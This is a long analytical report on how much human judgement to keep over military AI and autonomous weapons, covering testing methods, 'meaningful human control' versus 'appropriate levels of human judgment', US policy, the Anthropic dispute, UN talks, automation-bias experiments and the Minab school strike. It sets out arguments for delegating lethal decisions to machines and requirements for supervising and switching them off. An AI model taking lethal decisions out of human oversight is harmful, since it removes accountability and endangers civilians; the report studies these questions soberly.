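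Testers can also check these systems by changing one input at a time, a method that exposed a setting with no effect in COA-Bench. If they change the weather in DASH 2's infrared example from clear sky to cloud, the infrared weapon should drop from the top of the list. If they change only a unit's name, the output should stay the same. If they delete half of the reports, the system's stated confidence should fall.

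Finally, testers should check how the system behaves outside its operating envelope. The supply truck's envelope excludes snow, so they should send it into a simulated snowstorm. The correct response is to recognise the snow, stop its normal planning and hand the decision to the dispatcher. This would count as a failure in a test that scores only plans.

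## How much human judgement should be kept: the arguments and the rules

Tests that estimate how often a system makes mistakes cannot settle which decisions a commander should hand over to it, because that also depends on law, morality and what could be lost by waiting for a person. The dominant phrases in the debate about weapons are "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment".

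### Control and judgement

Article 36, a British disarmament group, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a condition for every individual attack. Under this standard, a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings, decide on the attack and be able to stop it in time. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", meaning a well-informed human decision about the use of force, but leaves open when the person makes that decision and how many attacks it covers.

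An American paper for the UN talks in 2018 explained the preference for "judgment" over "control" by arguing that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with hardly any judgement. Article 36 had already written that pressing a fire button when a computer prompts it did not count as control. Both sides therefore reject approval by reflex, but they differ over whether a person must consider each attack.

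Neither phrase has an agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats described theirs in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. Terms such as "human in the loop" are also imprecise. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control, describes "human in the loop" as a simplified way to express how people relate to automated processes.

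In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more precise account of meaningful human control, with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who deploy it, and at least one person who understands both the system and its moral significance must take responsibility for what it does. The supply truck that delivered water and left the ammunition fails the first condition, even though a person wrote its requirements. Under this account, having someone watch a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control.

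An attack involves at least four decisions. Neither phrase comes with an official list of who must make them, but a reasonable reading is:

| Decision | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A commander, before the mission | A commander, before the mission |
| Accepting the picture | The person who authorises the attack, using current information | A person, or tested software that a commander has reason to trust |
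| Choosing the option | A person, for each attack | A person, or software within a commander's limits |
| Releasing the weapon | A person, who can still call it off | A person, or an approved weapon that a commander has activated |

### Arguments for keeping the decision with people

The legal argument rests on two rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The argument runs as follows:

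1. Whoever attacks must apply both rules to the circumstances of that attack.
2. Those circumstances include whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a soldier trying to surrender, and how much a bridge matters to the operation this afternoon.
3. Software cannot evaluate such things reliably, and nobody can fix the answers in advance.
4. A person must therefore evaluate them, close enough to the attack for the facts still to hold.

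One objection is that software keeps improving. Current models can take in far more context than the rules that misclassified the Tornado in 2003. This helps more with distinction than with proportionality, because sensor data cannot determine how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. A commander can avoid that weighing by setting a strict limit, such as no attack if any civilian is within 200 metres. The software then only has to detect civilians, but it must do so reliably.

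Another objection, and the position of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, is that the law binds people and not weapons. A commander who activates a weapon must judge that its use will be lawful, and the weapon does not need to make legal determinations. This is right, but it means the commander's judgement has to cover everything the weapon might attack until it stops. That is realistic for 20 minutes over open water but not for a day over a city. The legal argument therefore supports tight limits on time, area and type of target, but it does not prove that a person must approve every shot.

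The argument from responsibility comes mainly from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the premise that a just war requires somebody who can fairly answer for the deaths in it. His example is an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argues that the programmers cannot fairly answer for this if they disclosed the system's limits, or if the system has since learned to act in ways they could not predict. The officer who sent the weapon cannot fairly answer for it if the order did not determine which targets the weapon chose, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, and compares them to child soldiers, whom officers cannot fully control and who are not fully responsible themselves.

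The usual objection is that people are responsible for the risks they take as well as the results they intend. If an officer knows that the software misreads one surrender in 50 and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender, the officer is reckless. Sparrow considered this objection and thought it unfair to blame an officer for the weapon's choices. His reply is convincing only when nobody could have foreseen the behaviour. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that keep learning in use, and much weaker against a fixed system used only in conditions where it has been well tested.

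Responsibility can also shift to developers. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes the military ethicist Jovana Davidovic, who argues that developers' decisions drive more of the outcome as a system becomes more autonomous. This suggests that companies and procurement officials should be held accountable for design choices, though current military law holds commanders accountable much more readily.

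Even when a person operates the weapon, no one may be held accountable for an error. Human crews operated the Patriot batteries, yet US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. Formal rules can at least specify who is responsible. The parties to the UN weapons convention agreed in 2019 that human responsibility "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). But if the officer named as responsible lacks the time, information or authority to prevent an error, the rule only determines who is blamed for it.

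Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave prominence to the argument from dignity in a 2013 report. The argument's central premise is that a decision to kill should be made by someone who can recognise what a life is worth and decline to take it. A machine can do neither, so it treats a human being as an object that matches a pattern. If the premise is right, making the machine more accurate would not resolve the objection, because having a machine kill an enemy soldier would wrong the soldier even if the killing were lawful.

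Critics reply that artillery shells cannot recognise anyone either, and that a soldier who kills out of hatred shows no respect for dignity. Defenders can answer that the gunner decided to fire at that place and time. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over one valley for an hour has also made a decision, though a less specific one. This is a difference of degree, so it is hard to see why dignity should support an absolute rule. The dignity argument also does not apply when the target is an incoming missile. It is most useful as a reason to treat weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at objects.

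### Arguments for delegating it

The argument from speed is that some attacks arrive faster than people can evaluate them, so a commander who insists on human approval will lose lives that a machine could have saved. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) gives the example of a swarm of small drones, which may require faster decisions than one person can make. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against drones, said at the time that the military lacked the authority to take the human out of the loop.

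This argument justifies delegation only where delay would lead to deaths. Software in the DASH experiments could produce plans in eight seconds, but that does not mean a headquarters needs them that fast. If both sides accept the argument and each speeds up because the other has, both will have less time to notice a false alarm. However, a ship's captain facing real missiles cannot avoid this risk by waiting.

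One argument for autonomy is that an enemy with a jammer can disable any weapon that needs a person's approval. This supports less autonomy than it first appears to. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate without a signal from the pilot. A human decision made before the link failed still governed the attack. Letting a weapon continue towards a target that somebody has selected delegates much less than letting it look for a new one.

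In practice, it can be hard to establish whether an attack was fully autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the attacks were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a person carries out the drone's precision strikes.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the most ambitious case for delegation. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do:

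1. Soldiers commit violations, partly out of fear, anger and exhaustion. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.
2. A robot has none of these emotions. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure.
3. Engineers could add an "ethical governor", software that blocks any shot that would break the law of war or the rules of engagement.
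4. If such a machine would kill fewer civilians than a soldier in the same place, refusing to use it costs innocent lives.

Arkin does not claim that existing machines meet this standard, and has supported a moratorium until they do. His conditional claim is hard to reject, because anyone who cares about civilians has to care whether a machine would harm fewer of them. But the governor can block only what the software recognises, so it would not protect a surrendering soldier whom the system misidentified. A robot without fear or anger also lacks pity, which sometimes stops a soldier from taking a lawful but needless shot. One flaw can affect a thousand copies of the same robot on the same day.

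A deeper problem is that the argument compares a machine with an unaided soldier. A force could instead require both to agree, so that the person decides and the governor can veto the decision. Suppose each would approve an attack on a civilian 5% of the time and correctly recognise 90% of real targets. If their errors are independent, together they would approve an attack on a civilian only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and on a real target 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The real benefit would be smaller, because both may rely on the same camera and their errors will partly coincide. Even so, most of Arkin's evidence about soldiers supports letting a machine veto attacks at least as strongly as it supports letting one initiate them.

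### A missile salvo and a town

The arguments lead to different answers in different fights. Suppose a warship's radar detects eight missiles 24 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. They will hit in 80 seconds. If the ship has to launch its interceptors at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew has one minute to decide. An officer who spends ten seconds on each missile can approve six launches, and the other two missiles get through. Approving a defence against the whole salvo takes only ten seconds, and switching to automatic mode beforehand uses none of the minute.

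Here the case for delegation is strong. The targets are objects, so dignity is not at stake. An object flying fast and low at a warship is rarely civilian, and the captain who turned on the automatic mode can answer for that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which proposes a minimum time for human review of attacks, would exempt time-critical defensive systems. The human judgement that matters is deciding beforehand when to use the automatic mode and which directions, speeds and heights it covers. The Patriot batteries of 2003 show the risk of deciding this badly, since they were guarding against a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

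Suppose armed drones are searching a town where one resident in 100 is an enemy fighter, and their software classifies fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time. Half of the people it flags as fighters would be civilians, because fighters are so rare. Air-defence classifiers have the same base-rate problem.

The picture also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a person confirms that a courtyard contains two fighters and no civilians. If civilians enter at random, on average once every ten minutes, the probability that none has entered after t minutes is e^(−t/10), which is 90% after one minute, 61% after five and 5% after 30. If a civilian boat enters a patch of open sea once every 20 hours on average, the probability that none has entered after 30 minutes is still about 98%. A commander's decision can therefore cover a much longer period at sea than in a town.

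Speed matters less in the town as well. Waiting for a person usually risks losing a target, and a drone that loses its link can fly home. The main exception is when the fighters are shooting at friendly troops, and then the troops can often confirm who is shooting. Arkin's argument would apply if a machine had shown that it could tell fighters from residents better than people can, but a town is where that is hardest to show. A defensible division of the four decisions would be:

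| Decision | Missile salvo | Search in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The captain, in advance | The commander, in advance |
| Accepting the picture | Software, using criteria that the captain has approved | A person, just before the attack |
| Choosing the option | Software | A person, who may use software's suggestions |
| Releasing the weapon | Software, with an officer able to stop it | A person, with software able to block the shot |

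Many cases lie between these. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The brigade selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. One remedy is for the commander's approval to expire when the facts behind it change, so that the swarm would need new approval once the formation had broken up.

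### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy permits autonomous weapons but puts conditions on them. Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so an article in War on the Rocks calls the Pentagon's supposed ban on fully autonomous weapons a myth. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. Pelini said in 2021 that policy did require one, but that stricter limit may have come from the rules of engagement then in force.

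The US Department of Defense directive also requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against an adaptive enemy and finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot finish within those limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If it has lost its link, it can only end the attack, so the limits a commander sets before launch matter a great deal. Operators must have a readily understandable interface and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

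An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice, before formal development begins and before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Because an approval, like a test result, holds only for particular conditions, a substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review.

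Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they target objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles in the same way
- certain weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects

The exemption for saturation attacks fits the missile salvo almost exactly. An autonomous drone that hunted people in a town would need both approvals.

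The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, though separate Pentagon rules still require a legal review of new weapons. A waiver is reasonable in a war where the enemy changes tactics every week, but it removes scrutiny when commanders are under the most pressure. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

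Critics find the central standard too loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) faulted the Pentagon for repeating the phrase about human judgement from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. Scharre (2023), a vice president at the think tank CNAS, said the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN and that changing it would have been very significant. Keeping the phrase preserved flexibility but left each approving official to decide what "appropriate" means.

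Another weakness, according to Deveraux (2026), is that the Pentagon's policy describes how to develop and approve lethal autonomous weapons but leaves a gap in guidance on using them in the field. Deveraux proposes a framework for users with four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Such a framework would help with the scattered tanks, because approval in Washington does not settle how long a brigade's decision about one formation remains good.

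### The 2026 memorandum and the dispute with Anthropic

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and leaves commanders accountable for meeting their obligations. It does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep, define or drop it.

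The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public since, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never be public.

The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". That guidance included the rule, which DiNapoli quotes, against using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The memorandum's public text does not replace that rule, though the classified annex or other policy may.

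Part of the memorandum responds to a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

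The courts have disagreed about the government's response. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two rulings. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

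The memorandum adopts the government's side of this argument as policy. No company may be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that observers largely regard this as a response to the Anthropic case, and that the memorandum places accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

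Anthropic's proposed limit was stricter than American policy, since the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review. The government has a good argument that elected officials and commanders, who answer to the public, should decide how the country fights. A force also cannot base its plans on software that a supplier might switch off during a war. But developers may know best where their model fails, and refusing to sell it for one use is different from disabling it in the field. A blanket contractual ban is still crude, because it would treat defence against a missile salvo the same as a search in a town. Congress can distinguish between such cases openly, and its rules would apply to every supplier.

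### The Senate's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so within a week of the memorandum. Its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), includes Section 1653, "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense", and related sections on autonomous weapons and prohibited uses of AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the committee's text would require:

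- **Supervision.** Human operators must be able to supervise a system, and it must give them adequate data to monitor it.
- **Termination.** The system must have a way for people to intervene or end its operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- **Records.** The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- **Review and testing.** The directive's approval process would become law, along with standards for testing.
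- **Incidents.** The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Nobody could use autonomy or AI for the decision to launch or detonate one.

The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Its main advance is to turn part of a vague standard into features that engineers can build and inspectors can check. Investigators could use the records to establish why a weapon selected its target, and units could use the repository to warn each other. The Patriot crews in 2003 might have received a warning through such a repository.

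Supervision and termination are harder to guarantee. An operator cannot stop a jammed drone, and the report on the text does not offer a solution. Testing may also be underfunded. The committee would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking these systems, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The bill is less strict than news coverage made it sound. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which sets a condition on autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Small Wars Journal reports that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's memorandum by keeping humans involved in the use of force. But the committee also urged the Pentagon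 to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to Arms Control Today. The bill would permit an autonomous weapon that had passed review, kept records and allowed for supervision.

The text drew on several proposals, mostly a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which had its own design and safety requirements. The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed and Coons language into its draft, so putting the directive into law had support from both parties.

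A law is harder to change than a directive. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia quoted in Small Wars Journal, points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise its own directives. Tsotniashvili also warns that the bill could preserve "the appearance of human control" unless Congress adds ways to hold people accountable.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to planning software, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in the House bill for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The Pentagon would have to establish or revise guidelines for such systems, including those used for operational planning and target development. The provision would therefore cover decisions to accept a system's picture of the situation and choose a course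 of action, which can determine whether an attack goes ahead before anybody activates a weapon.

In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in the final bill. The compromise bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, dated 8 December, has no heading equivalent to Section 1653 in its first two titles, which cover procurement and research and testing. But the Senate had placed its provisions much later, among the sections on cyber operations and AI, so these headings do not show whether negotiators kept the Senate's requirements.

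### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The Red Cross set out detailed proposals in 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them. People would also have to be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off in time. Under these rules, a ship could still defend itself automatically against a missile salvo, but an autonomous search for fighters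 in a town would be illegal. The proposals suit those two cases well, but they would also forbid a weapon that met Arkin's standard, even if it harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

China's position on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than it sounds. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese paper from 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, works without any human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban based on this definition would affect hardly any real programmes.

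Other military powers have been openly reluctant. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. The United States has preferred non-binding commitments and its own standard of human judgement. The International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* also lists China, India, Israel, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and others among the states that have consistently resisted calls for negotiations. France and Germany, among others, have supported prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest.

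The group of governmental experts had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Its 2025 draft combined the rival phrases by calling for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. In September 2026, AFP reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text. This is an achievement after 12 years of talks, but the text would bind countries only if they turned it into a protocol and ratified it, and any party can still block a protocol within the convention.

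Supporters of a treaty could also start negotiations in the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority, or on their own, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution calling for further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed and 15 countries abstaining. Supporters could probably agree on stricter rules by either route, but the rules would not bind the countries that stayed out, probably including several of those building the most advanced weapons.

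## Whether human review works in practice

The rules in dispute, from the Pentagon's directive to the Red Cross proposals, rely on people to stop bad attacks. This works only if the person who must approve an attack can recognise a bad proposal and reject it.

### What approval has to involve

Approval needs four things to count as judgement:

- **Time** to check the facts on which the proposal depends.
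- **Independent information** that the software did not use, such as a fresh image or a report from another unit.
- **Competence** in the task itself, and knowledge of where the software tends to fail.
- **A real possibility of refusing**, without having to prove the software wrong or risk one's career.

The Patriot crew in the Tornado case lacked the first two.

Adding reviewers does not make up for a lack of independent information. Suppose 40% of wrong targets look right on file because the file itself is wrong, and each reviewer catches half of the others. If k people review the file separately, the share of wrong targets that gets through is:

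0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ᵏ

One reviewer misses 70% of the wrong targets and three together miss about 48%, but adding more reviewers cannot bring the share missed below 40%. One person who checks a current satellite image and catches 80% of all wrong targets misses only 20%, fewer than any of these groups.

One way to test whether reviewers are using their judgement is to slip proposals with known errors into exercises and count how many they catch. This is a better test than the approval rate, because someone who approves 99% of proposals may be careless, or the proposals may be good. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding fake weapons to images of bags.

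### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training"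 or was still in testing.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people with limited knowledge. But this measure includes changes from wrong to right, so it is better evidence of reliance on AI than of bias. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little sound judgement to give up by following the AI.

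Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
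|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is more useful for judging a reviewer, because the row above it also counts trials in which the advice was right. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and AI background, so the cadets' better practice scores do not seem to explain the gap. Military training may explain it, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove this. The survey date may also matter, because the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar.

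Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the number of trials suggests that they include cases in which the participant's first answer was already right. Rejecting correct advice can be deadly, though. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

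Two features of the experiments probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using a planning tool usually sees the machine's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a tool in service would be right much more often. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a tool get a hundred targets right may therefore be more likely than a cadet to miss its first mistake.

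### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Agent Network builds on software from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. The department says that it does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

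Software does the searching and drafting, and people choose. The announcement includes a promise of rigorous testing but no error rate or minimum review time. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such AI agents.

Faster drafting could improve review. If a decision is due in 20 minutes and a staff needs 16 to write the options, as in one of the DASH experiments, four minutes remain for checking them. Software that drafts them in eight seconds leaves nearly all 20 minutes for checking. But if the commander uses the speed to make ten decisions in those 20 minutes, each gets only two. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than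 humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

It is harder to review what the agents leave out. Commanders can question an option on the screen, but they may never learn about a report that the software filtered out as unimportant. Kahn and colleagues could not test this kind of error, in which people fail to act because a machine raised no alert. Having analysts check a random sample of what the agents discarded would be a sensible precaution.

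### Review at the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combined satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

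Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one every 86 seconds. If N reviewers work in parallel around the clock, each target gets an average of about 1.4 × N minutes of one person's time:

| Reviewers on duty | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
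| 100 | 2.4 hours |

The value of N for this campaign does not appear to be public. Twenty is a reasonable guess for a lean team. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But those 20 people did the whole job, not just the reviewing. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all check every target, the 29 minutes per target becomes less than ten minutes for each of them. Strikes also come in waves. If 200 targets need approval in one hour, 20 reviewers have six minutes for each target.

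However, much of the review can take place before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that US Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades, that military lawyers scrutinize. People normally check these targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The 86-second figure therefore measures the pace of the strikes, and people could have far longer to review a known building. The pace matters most for moving or newly found targets, because nobody could have checked them in advance.

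### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) found that the school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The school had once been part of the base, but a fence had separated the two for more than a decade. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, puts the death toll between 157 and 168 and has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

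The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible, but the government has not formally accepted the finding. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", and later acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

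Press reports, based mostly on unnamed officials, blame outdated intelligence. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

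CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports a more serious failure. His sources say senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also relies on CNN, adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

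The part that AI played is less clear. Newsweek cites press reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes, and EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts instead. They argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. The two accounts could both be true, because software can recommend a target based on a wrong entry that people left in a database. In that case, the recommendation would add no evidence that the site was military.

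Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Both statements may be accurate, but a person can make the final decision without anyone having checked the target properly.

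The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April, but Central Command kept it, and it was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek. By early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official told Cohen the investigation was meant to replace this review. By comparison, after a 2021 drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain what had happened and accept responsibility.

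Measured against the four conditions for judgement, the reports leave large gaps:

| Condition | What press reports indicate | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staff normally recheck fixed targets in the last two days | How long anyone spent on this target |
| Independent information | Public sources showed the school, but the target data did not | Whether anyone compared old and new images |
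| Competence | One analyst had recognised the school years earlier | Who reviewed the target in February, and with what training |
| Possibility of refusing | Senior commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Whether a junior reviewer could have held the target back |

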